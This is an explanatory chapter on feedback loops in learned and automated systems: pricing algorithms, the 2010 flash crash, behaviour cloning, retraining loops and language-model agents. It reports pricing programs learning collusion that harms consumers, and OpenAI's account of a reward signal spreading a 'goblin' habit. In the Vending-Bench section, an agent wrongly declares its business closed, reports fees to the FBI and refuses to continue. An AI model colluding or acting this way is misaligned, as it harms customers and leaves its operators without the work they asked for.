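The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next few periods both prices returned to about their earlier levels. This brief price war made undercutting unprofitable, though the learning rule specified neither the high price nor the punishment.

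Language models can produce similar results without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, and apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how far above that level the prices rose.

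Economists disagree about what this means for real markets. The Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and at one price a day, 365,000 periods would take a thousand years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and concluded that there was no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that seemingly collusive prices can result from too little experimentation rather than a sophisticated strategy. A company could avoid the wait by training its program in simulation, but the program would then face rivals and customers unlike the simulated ones. The language-model experiments weaken the objection about time, though their markets were also artificial.

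The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Assad and colleagues in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations after they adopted pricing algorithms. Margins rose only where all the competing stations had adopted them, which suggests that interaction between the algorithms mattered, not just better pricing by each station. But Assad and colleagues had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. The study therefore supports the simulations but does not show that the stations' programs had learned to punish price cuts.

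### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can affect one another within seconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply, wiping out roughly $1 trillion in value, and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published the official account that September. It describes how a large investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of US shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Its designers had probably treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but many of these trades only passed the same contracts around. An automatic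 five-second pause on the futures exchange interrupted this cycle, and prices began to recover.

The exchange's operator, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on one seller, noting that more than half of the order sold while prices were rising again. The data firm Nanex also rejected the account of how the selling program behaved. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to market manipulation of this kind, but how much it contributed to the crash is still disputed. The feedback loop the regulators described is plausible but probably not the whole explanation.

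### Many buyers watching one price

In an analysis for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues predict that AI purchasing agents could create similar loops in ordinary retail markets. Suppose a few companies sell much the same insurance or electricity, and many customers have agents that shop for them. One company lowers its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. If the company raises its price in response to the surge, the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. Reid and colleagues cite no case of purchasing agents doing this, but they expect the risk to grow as more buyers and sellers use agents.

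A made-up market shows how the cycle could work. Sellers A and B have 500 customers each. A charges 10 and B charges 11. After every round, a seller with more than 500 customers raises its price by 1, and a seller with fewer lowers it by 1. The table compares a market where all 1,000 customers check prices every round with one where only a tenth of each seller's customers do.

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's customers if all agents check | A's customers if a tenth check |
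|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 495 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 1,000 | 546 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 491 |

The prices are the same in both markets. If all the agents check at the same time, A alternates between having every customer and having none. If they take turns, the number of A's customers eventually swings between about 474 and 526. Every agent follows a sensible rule in either case, and the danger comes from how many act at once.

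Reading the same prices and pursuing the same goal is enough to make real agents move together, even if they are not identical. Many of them may also run on the same few language models.

### Changing one controller or changing the links

Some remedies change only one controller. A car maker can lengthen its ACC's time gap or raise k₂, and a wave-damping car can hold a steadier speed. This works well in a single lane, where a disturbance has to pass through the improved car. Changing one agent does little in the made-up market, because if one agent refuses to switch, the other 999 still move together. Waymo had the unusual advantage of being able to update every car in the lot, though its first update still moved the problem to the street.

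Other remedies change how the controllers affect one another. Cooperative cruise control adds a radio link that can alert a car to braking ahead before its own sensors detect it. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test of four cars that were string unstable with ordinary ACC and string stable with the cooperative version. Even with a link, short gaps can still be unstable. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found string stability in simulations at time gaps above 0.4 seconds, but growing disturbances at 0.2 seconds.

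For markets, Reid and colleagues recommend *circuit breakers*, which pause or slow trading when too many agents act alike, and compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its purchase. Circuit breakers interrupt the loop, as the pause did in 2010. Delays give people time to step in, but they can also make a feedback loop less stable. In the made-up market, if every purchase takes effect one round late while the sellers keep adjusting, the difference between the two prices swings up to 3 instead of 1. Delays that differ between agents would help more, since they would stop the agents from all moving in the same round.

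Sellers gain from learned price collusion, so they have little reason to change their own programs. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to watch for synchronised price rises and to require sellers to monitor their agents' reasoning. A marketplace could then suspend the agents involved, which no single shopper or honest competitor can do.

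## Learned controllers that change their own inputs

The pricing programs learned from data that their own prices had helped to produce. A learned controller with no competitors can have the same problem, because its actions help determine which situations it meets next. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a controller trained on and those it meets in use. New weather or a new city can cause one, but in a closed loop the controller's own actions can too.

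### One small steering error

*Behaviour cloning* trains a controller to copy an expert. The expert performs the task while a computer records each observation and the action the expert takes. Training then adjusts the controller until its actions match the expert's as closely as possible, on average over the recording. The method suits skills that are hard to write down as rules, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI*.

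Suppose a network learns to steer by copying a driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. The network steers the car 2 cm too far right each second, even when the car is exactly on the driver's line. Away from that line, the camera images are less like those the network learned from, and each second it adds a further error of half the car's current distance from the line. The car is 2 cm off after one second, 5 cm after two and 9.5 cm after three. After eight seconds it is almost a metre off.

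An engineer who tested the network on the recorded images would find an error of only 2 cm per second, because every image shows the road from where the human driver had put the car. The recording also contains few examples of recovery, since a careful driver seldom needs it. The first error can also come from outside training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists noisy sensors and delayed commands among the causes.

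A standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers let the learned policy act, ask an expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat. This requires an expert who stays available and a policy that is safe to run while it still makes mistakes.

### Errors that grow with the square of the task

*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) recounts an early result, proved by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, on how much worse a clone can do in use than on its recordings. The clone's expected error can grow with the square of the task's length.

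The reasoning is short. Suppose a clone picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in states the expert would visit. After its first mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step 1 can cost T errors, one at step 2 can cost T − 1, and so on, so the expected total is at most

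ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the clone would average 0.1 mistakes along the expert's path, but up to about 5 when its own actions determine the path. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises that upper limit to about 20.

This argument relies on counting wrong actions, which works for chess moves or words because a clone can match the expert exactly. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a clone almost never outputs exactly the expert's angle. It therefore counts as wrong at almost every step, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

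### Exponential errors in stable systems

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied this case and proved a much worse result, under assumptions that look favourable:

- The system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, so the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially.
- The expert's policy is deterministic and smooth. Similar states get similar actions.
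- The learner does not know the equations of the system.
- The learner has only recordings, and cannot try out actions or question the expert.

The theorem concerns clones that are also smooth and act only on the current state. Any random noise they add to their actions cannot depend on the state. On some tasks, the error of such clones on the expert's states can be made small, while their error in use over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H as large, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

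The result holds for every training method, including *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses recordings to find actions that score well instead of copying the recorded actions. It is a worst-case result, meaning that every method fails on at least one system in the family, but not necessarily on most of them.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. Each has a state of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and two actions, u₁ and u₂. With the parameter value from the proof, system A is

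x₁′ = 1.25x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁

x₂′ = −0.375x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u₂

and system B is

x₁′ = −0.9375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁

x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + u₂

Both settle to zero if nobody acts. In A, x₁ would grow by 25% per step on its own, but a positive x₁ drives x₂ down, and the lower x₂ then pulls x₁ back toward zero.

In both systems, the expert's u₁ includes −0.375x₂, which cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁. It also includes a correction for x₁, which is −1.25x₁ in A and +0.9375x₁ in B. The recordings that pass through this region all have x₁ = 0, so the correction is always zero in them, and the data cannot be used to tell A from B.

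A clone that copies the recordings learns the term −0.375x₂. Training must also set a coefficient a for x₁, but the recordings give no evidence about the right value. Once a small error makes x₁ differ from zero, each step multiplies it by 1.25 + a in system A, or by −0.9375 + a in system B. The multipliers always differ by 2.1875, so whatever a is, at least one has a magnitude greater than 1. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.16, makes the error grow by about 9% per step in both systems. In A, x₂ had restrained x₁, and copying the expert removed that effect.

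A policy that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert. The full proof adds an earlier step that is hard to learn exactly, so the clone is certain to make the small initial error.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on a system of this kind, with 8,192 demonstrations, and ran them for up to 32 steps. They compared simple cloning with two methods common in robotics. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them in stages into an action, so it can represent several plausible actions for one situation. *Action chunking* outputs a sequence of actions that the robot carries out before using its sensors again. Simple cloning's errors grew quickly. The diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further.

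During training, the simple clone's error on held-out recordings fell while its error in use rose. Random actions and no action both eventually did better than every learned policy. The system was harmless when left alone, but feedback from an imperfect copy made the errors grow.

### Better policies and better data

Several kinds of policy can avoid the problem in the theorem because they are not "simple" in its sense. In the example, a policy could alternate between a = −1.25 and a = 0.9375. In either system, one of these values sets x₁ to zero, and the other multiplies the error by about 2.2, but only once. Simchowitz and colleagues describe this approach for a one-number version of the problem, along with policies that choose between the two corrections at random or switch abruptly as the state changes.

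How well these tricks work depends on the system. If the system is unstable without control and its state has enough dimensions, the error of any policy trained only on the expert's recordings can double at every step.

Better recordings help even simple clones. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are smoothly spread out in every direction, the bound on a clone's error grows only in proportion to the task's length. In the example, a few recordings with x₁ away from zero would show which correction the expert uses.

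*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives general guarantees for two of these ideas, the first of which is chunking. A robot ignores its sensors while it carries out a chunk, and if the system is stable by itself, any deviation shrinks during that time. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system's stability. The robot must carry out the chunk, because predicting several actions and using only the first does not give this guarantee.

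Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast inner controller holds the arm at whatever position the policy commands. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller.

The second guarantee covers systems that are unstable without the expert. Random noise disturbs the expert's actions during some demonstrations, but the computer records the actions the expert intended, so the recordings include small deviations and the expert's corrections. With a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations, the bound on the error grows in proportion to the task's length. On HalfCheetah, one round of such data worked about as well as DAgger's repeated rounds, but recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the result. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may not suit robots doing delicate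 work with their hands.

### Pauses that a robot cannot time

Chunking may help real robots mainly in another way, by compensating for a policy's short memory. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, point out that human demonstrators rely on memory when they pause, or line a part up several times before inserting it. A policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of how long it has been pausing, so it may keep pausing or lining up until time runs out. Executing a whole chunk of actions can carry it through the pause and into the next step.

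To test this, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrators with programs that used only information available to the policy. In all four simulated tasks, the policies then did best when they took new camera input after every action. When the researchers added pauses and repeated alignments to the program for one task, screwing a leg into a table, chunks became useful again. Three rounds of DAgger-style correction, which should reduce compounding errors, barely changed the best chunk length.

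Policies with a longer memory no longer needed long chunks. After training on 1,000 demonstrations by the program with added pauses, policies that were given 12 to 20 frames and acted in short chunks succeeded in 93.2% of attempts at the table task, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. On a real robot tipping a single pill out of a bottle, extending the memory from two frames to eight reduced the best chunk length from eight actions to two and raised the success rate.

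These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunks helped in a simulated task even though the expert was a deterministic program with no hidden memory. The amount of data may explain most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations in that task, and Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding errors mattered with 100 demonstrations, but much less with 200 or more. Compounding error is therefore likely to be the bigger danger when demonstrations are scarce. The 2025 theorem also doesn't apply to a policy with a long memory, because it covers only clones that act on the current state.

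### Driving tests with and without feedback

Developers of driverless cars have large libraries of recorded drives, so they often test a program by comparing its planned path with the one the human driver took. Such open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

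Early evidence suggested that open-loop scores were a poor guide to closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Dauner and colleagues that found no meaningful correlation between distance from the human's path and the quality of closed-loop driving. In a 2023 competition, the program with the best open-loop score drove poorly when its actions affected what happened next. In 2024, Li and colleagues matched the best open-loop results on a widely used dataset with a small network that had no view of the road and received only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration.

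Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in newer programs. Of the seven they compared, UniAD stayed closest to the human paths but had the second-worst closed-loop score. Hydra-NeXt deviated from those paths by about a quarter more than UniAD and had the best score.

A recording of a human driver contains only one of several acceptable paths. If the driver went round a parked van, a program that safely waits behind it scores badly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this problem alongside the lack of feedback.

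NAVSIM, a newer test, is meant to fix this. It takes a program's plan for the next four seconds and checks whether the car would hit anything, leave the road or fail to make progress. Other vehicles still follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation of 220 short routes in which other vehicles react to the car. For the eight programs with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean both tests put them in the same order.

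The exceptions show that a four-second test can miss some problems. SafeDrive had the best marks of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait for the next one and fall behind schedule. Each penalty for slowness multiplies its score by 0.7.

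Eight programs are a small sample, and a program's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 result from Waymo, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together predictably within one family of networks as data and computing power increased, but that this relationship did not hold between different designs. A developer comparing versions of its own network therefore has more reason to trust an open-loop score than a regulator comparing rival products does.

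In closed-loop simulation, the simulated drivers may not behave like real ones. *DriveE2E* (2025) instead surrounds the test car with replayed real traffic and generates what the car sees from wherever it has driven. The car's errors can accumulate, but a replayed vehicle behind it will not slow down if it brakes. Because each kind of test misses something, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one with traffic that reacts.

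### Retraining on data that a model has changed

A learned system can also change its inputs over weeks or months. A company releases a model, people respond to its outputs, and the company trains the next version on data that includes their responses. Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that affect what they predict.

In the simplest case the model is a single number θ, a prediction of some average. While people are using the prediction θ, the data have the mean a + εθ. Here a is what the mean would be if the prediction were zero, and ε is how far the mean moves for each unit of the prediction. Refitting the model sets the next prediction to the mean just observed:

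θ′ = a + εθ

The prediction stops changing when θ = a + εθ, which gives

θ* = a/(1 − ε)

Subtracting θ* from both sides of the refitting rule gives θ′ − θ* = ε(θ − θ*), so each refit multiplies the difference between the prediction and θ* by ε. Unless the prediction starts at θ*, repeated refitting converges to it only when |ε| is below 1. A controller that subtracts k times its current error follows the same rule, with 1 − k in place of ε.

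Suppose an app predicts how many minutes a road will take to drive, and a long prediction sends some drivers elsewhere, which makes the road faster. The table shows two such roads, both with θ* = 20 minutes and a first prediction of 25 minutes.

| Refit | Prediction if a = 30, ε = −0.5 | Prediction if a = 44, ε = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 27.2 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 11.4 |
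| 4 | 20.3 | 30.4 |

On the second road the drivers overreact, so each refit makes the next prediction worse. Smaller updates would prevent this. If each refit moved the prediction only halfway to the new mean, its distance from 20 minutes would shrink by 90% each time. More data would not help, because the app already measures the mean exactly.

When ε is positive, predictions reinforce themselves. With a = 1 and ε = 0.9, they settle at 10, ten times the average without feedback. The prediction then matches the data perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy check detects no error. If ε is above 1, predictions diverge from θ*, and smaller updates only slow the divergence.

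### OpenAI's goblins

Training a language model on its earlier outputs can reinforce its habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%, after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

The investigators first traced most mentions of goblins to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is roughly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets the investigators checked, the signal tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

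OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the model was not using that personality. The reward had changed behaviour outside the setting in which it was given, contrary to what was assumed.

According to OpenAI, a feedback loop could spread the habit further. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more such answers. Some of these became examples for later training, which made the next model more likely to mention goblins. The investigators found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits.

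OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

The evidence that the reward started the habit is strong. It is less clear how much reusing outputs in training added, because OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained without them. The habit's persistence in GPT-5.5 fits a loop through the training data, but the reward could also have affected that model directly. Mentions of goblins were easy to notice, but a company could miss a similar drift in tone or judgement for much longer.

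### Learning while the loop runs

The time between acting and learning can be much shorter than a model generation. A language-model agent's earlier outputs become part of its input within a single task, and some physical controllers adjust their networks at every step. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) distinguishes three errors that arise when engineers train a network for a control loop and then run it in that loop.

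The *identification error* comes from how engineers collect the data. An unstable machine, such as a walking robot, needs a working controller during recording. That controller reacts to disturbances, so its actions correlate with them, and the network may learn this correlation as if it were a property of the machine. The *action error* appears when the trained network starts to act and moves the machine into states where its training no longer fits. The *tracking error* arises if the network keeps learning, because the best settings change with the machine's state and the network always lags behind them.

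Lippi tested these ideas on a simulated exoskeleton joint that stiffens as it bends. A conventional controller first moved the joint through small angles, up to about 0.3 radians, while a small network trained on the errors the controller failed to correct. The stiffening is almost undetectable at these angles, but at 1 radian it is 37 times as strong as at 0.3. The network then had to help the controller make much larger movements.

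With its settings frozen, the network made the joint diverge in 64 of 100 runs. The table gives the average squared error in following the intended movement for the other 36 runs:

| Controller | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With network learning at a suitable rate | 0.004 |
| With network learning too slowly | 0.710 |
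| With network learning too fast, without a limit on each update | 19.3 |

The fast learner failed because it reacted to every brief disturbance. Lippi derives that the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the greatest curvature of the error being minimised. This limit matches the earlier rule that a correction of k times the error works only if k is below 2. Lippi assumes that the joint settles much faster than the network learns, so that each update responds to a lasting error.

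The simulation supports learning during use, but it is weaker evidence that the frozen network caused its own distribution shift. Lippi also changed the task from small movements to large ones, so the network would have met unfamiliar states even if its actions had been perfect. A fairer test would keep the movements the same and change only the controller. In a separate comparison, a standard adaptive controller without a neural network did nearly as well as the learning network, with an error of 0.006. A network that keeps learning is also harder to verify before use, because its control rule keeps changing after engineers have checked it.

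## Language-model agents in closed loops

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A *language-model agent* is a program that acts on some of this text and gives the model the results, which closes the loop. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a failing software test. Each turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The program assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives at this step. It includes the request, a list of tools and a record of earlier turns.
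2. The model produces text, which may include a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format to run a command, open a file or send an email.
3. The program checks the format and runs the tool.
4. The program adds the result, such as an error message, to the context, and the next turn begins.

Engineers call the surrounding program the *harness*. It also determines what to drop when the record grows too long, whether to retry a failed call, and when to stop.

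Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write this loop in nearly the same form as the equations for a physical machine. With c for the context, a for the action, o for the result and c′ for the next context,

a = π(c)

c′ = f(c, a, o)

except that the model picks a partly at random. They treat the context as the system's state. Strictly, it is only part of the state, because the files an agent has edited and the money it has spent also affect what happens next.

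### How much depends on the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, on long tasks, the harness often affects the results more than the choice between similarly capable models. They argue that the model receives only the part of the state that the harness puts into the context, retains nothing between calls unless the harness puts it back, and can correct a mistake only if the harness shows it the consequences. They therefore call the harness the controller and the model an open-loop policy inside it. Wang and colleagues instead treat the model as the controller. Since each action depends on both, the model and harness together are the controller π.

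The harness determines the *control lag*, the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the model receiving a signal to correct it. Until the signal arrives, the model keeps building on a faulty result.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, running each combination twice. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
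|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Shorter context, retries after tool failures | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| The same, plus self-checks and error recovery | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

The ratio depends a good deal on the study's design, because the researchers chose models that were close together on a public ranking and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They also report six reversals in which model scored higher, but three of these depend on a lead of one attempt out of 200. Results from another coding test support the general point. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with a different one, whereas the six leading models were within 4.9 points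 of one another on the standard harness.

### Text in place of measurements

As in a physical loop, an agent's small mistakes can lead to larger ones, but the feedback is different. A thermostat subtracts its reading from the setpoint to get an error with a size and a sign. As Wang and colleagues point out, an agent instead receives text, such as a compiler error or a page of search results. The agent can't subtract "two tests failed" from "fix the bug". Without a numerical error, the loop has no gain in the usual sense, and so no gain margin that an engineer could use to measure how close it is to instability.

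Zhang and colleagues define a stable agent as one whose expected distance from its goal never increases. They leave the distance measure to be chosen for each task, and they did not measure distance in their experiment. Some tasks supply a number that could be used, such as a bank balance, but it seldom covers everything the user wants.

Feedback loops that run on text also have faults that a thermostat doesn't. In *feedback blindness*, the model repeats its earlier plan despite a result that should have changed it. In *goal drift*, the model's output may increasingly follow recent error messages instead of the request as the context grows. A 200-word request makes up 10% of a 2,000-word context but only 1% of a 20,000-word one. Wang and colleagues recommend that harnesses regularly restate the task and make the model acknowledge each result before it plans the next action.

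### Five levels of agency

Agents can also change how they work. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, use this ability to distinguish agency from autonomy. A system has autonomy if it produces its actions without outside help, and agency if it can change the rule that produces them while it is running. MCAS on the 737 MAX had autonomy without agency, because it moved the stabiliser by itself but always followed the same rule.

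The framework has five levels of agency, each including the powers of the levels below it. The table applies these levels to a heating system.

| Level | What the system can change while running | Heating example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | An ordinary thermostat |
| 2 | Its settings and memory | It learns how fast the house cools and shifts its thresholds |
| 3 | Which ready-made strategy or tool it uses | It switches between a simple rule and a plan based on a weather forecast |
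| 4 | How its components connect | It adds a program that estimates whether anyone is home |
| 5 | Its goals | It starts to minimise the bill instead of holding 65 °F |

A language-model agent that keeps notes and chooses among tools is at level 3 or above. Adapting settings makes the controller vary over time, choosing strategies makes it switch, and reconnecting components changes the structure of the loop. Reasoning and tool calls add delay throughout. Control engineers can analyse each effect separately, but an agent can produce all of them at once, at times that depend on its own decisions.

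### Two stable controllers and an unstable loop

Switching can be dangerous even when every available strategy is safe. The standard illustration, from the control theorist Michael Branicky, uses two systems with a state of two numbers, x and y. In one version, system A is

dx/dt = −0.1x + y

dy/dt = −10x − 0.1y

and system B is

dx/dt = −0.1x + 10y

dy/dt = −x − 0.1y

Each system is stable on its own. Its state spirals clockwise towards zero, taking about two seconds per turn and ending each turn 18% closer. A's spiral is stretched along y, which swings about 3.2 times as far as x, while B's is stretched along x by the same ratio.

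The rule now uses B when x and y have the same sign and A when their signs differ. Starting from x = 0, y = 1, the state moves clockwise under B and reaches x = 3.01 when y is zero. The rule then switches to A, which carries the state to y = −9.05. Every quarter turn follows the stretching half of a spiral, and the rule switches before the other half can bring the state back. The table shows the distance from zero.

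| Quarter turns | A alone | B alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 2.72 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 82.0 |

An engineer who tested A and B separately would approve both. Switching between them makes the distance grow 82-fold in two seconds.

Waiting longer between switches prevents this. To see how long is enough, measure the deviation by V = 10x² + y² while A is running and by V = x² + 10y² while B is running. Between switches, V shrinks at a rate γ of 0.2 per second. At a switch, the change of measure can multiply V by a factor ν of at most 10. After t seconds with one switch every T seconds, V is therefore at most

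ν^(t/T) · e^(−γt)

times its starting value. This shrinks if

T > ln ν / γ

which here is about 11.5 seconds. The unstable rule switches every half second. The condition guarantees stability but is not necessary for it. With the rule reversed, so that A runs when the signs match, the system switches just as often but the distance falls by 70% every quarter turn.

### A shared stability budget

Eslami and Yu extend this condition to include adaptation and delay. Leaving out changes to the system's structure and goals, which add similar terms, it becomes

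γ > Lρ + βτ + (ln ν)/T

Here ρ is the speed of adaptation, τ is the total delay, and L and β measure how much ρ and τ, respectively, slow the decay. Eslami and Yu call this a *stability budget* because every term on the right uses up the same γ. An agent that takes longer to reason therefore has to switch strategies less often or adapt more slowly. Always choosing the strategy that looks best at the moment can violate the condition, even if each choice is sensible.

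One remedy is *hysteresis*, using separate thresholds for switching one way and switching back. The thermostat that turns on at 64 °F and off at 66 °F does this. If there is a limit to how fast the quantity that triggers the switch can change, the gap between the thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches.

Eslami and Yu simulated two controllers that were each stable alone. Without delay, the loop became unstable when the time between switches fell below roughly 1.2 to 1.35 seconds, and their formula predicts a threshold of 1.30 seconds. The match may be partly luck, because they took the decay rate γ = 0.609 from one controller without the simulation's delayed term. At zero delay, that term adds to the controller's own equations, and the slowest deviation then dies out at only about 0.10 per second.

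They then compared two cases with all three effects present. The loop settled with slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and at least four seconds between switches. It diverged with adaptation 23 times as fast, a delay of 0.2 seconds and switches as little as 0.4 seconds apart. Because all three changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. In the equations given for these runs, the adapting setting doesn't affect the plant's motion, so the runs can't show that fast adaptation did any harm.

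The simulations also contained no language model, and a simple rule based on the sign of one number made the switching decisions. Eslami and Yu set ambiguity in language to zero, and they acknowledge that the constants in their condition may be hard to establish for a language model. The budget is a good reason to limit how often an agent changes course, but nobody can yet calculate it for a coding assistant.

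### A simulated vending business

Experiments with actual language models have produced less clear-cut results. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated business that the company Andon Labs built to test how well agents stay on track over a long task. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent that restocks the machine and collects the cash. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The agent receives only the most recent 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it has tools for keeping notes.

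The score is the value of the cash and stock at the end. The table shows some of the results, from five runs of each model and one run by a person using the same tools.

| | Average score | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human | $844 | (one run) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Every model had runs that failed, usually in the same way. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email. Sometimes the goods arrived later that day, so the restocking failed. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem, but the models treated the failed attempt as a crisis.

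In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, and the model reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. Whenever it stopped using its tools, the harness prompted it to continue its mission, and it replied that no business existed. The model's own messages probably sustained the mistake, since each one stayed in the context for a time and seemed to be evidence that the business had closed. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run did recover, after the model reread a delivery email and noticed its date.

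A full memory does not explain these failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its history reached the 30,000-token limit, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before its history did. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer history than with a shorter one.

These models all used the same harness, yet their average scores differed by up to a factor of eight. The harness can matter most among models of similar ability, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but a much better model still makes a large difference.

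Results from newer models support this. The second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as suppliers who try to exploit the agent, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed on a slide from AI Engineer (2026). According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 in February 2026, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500.

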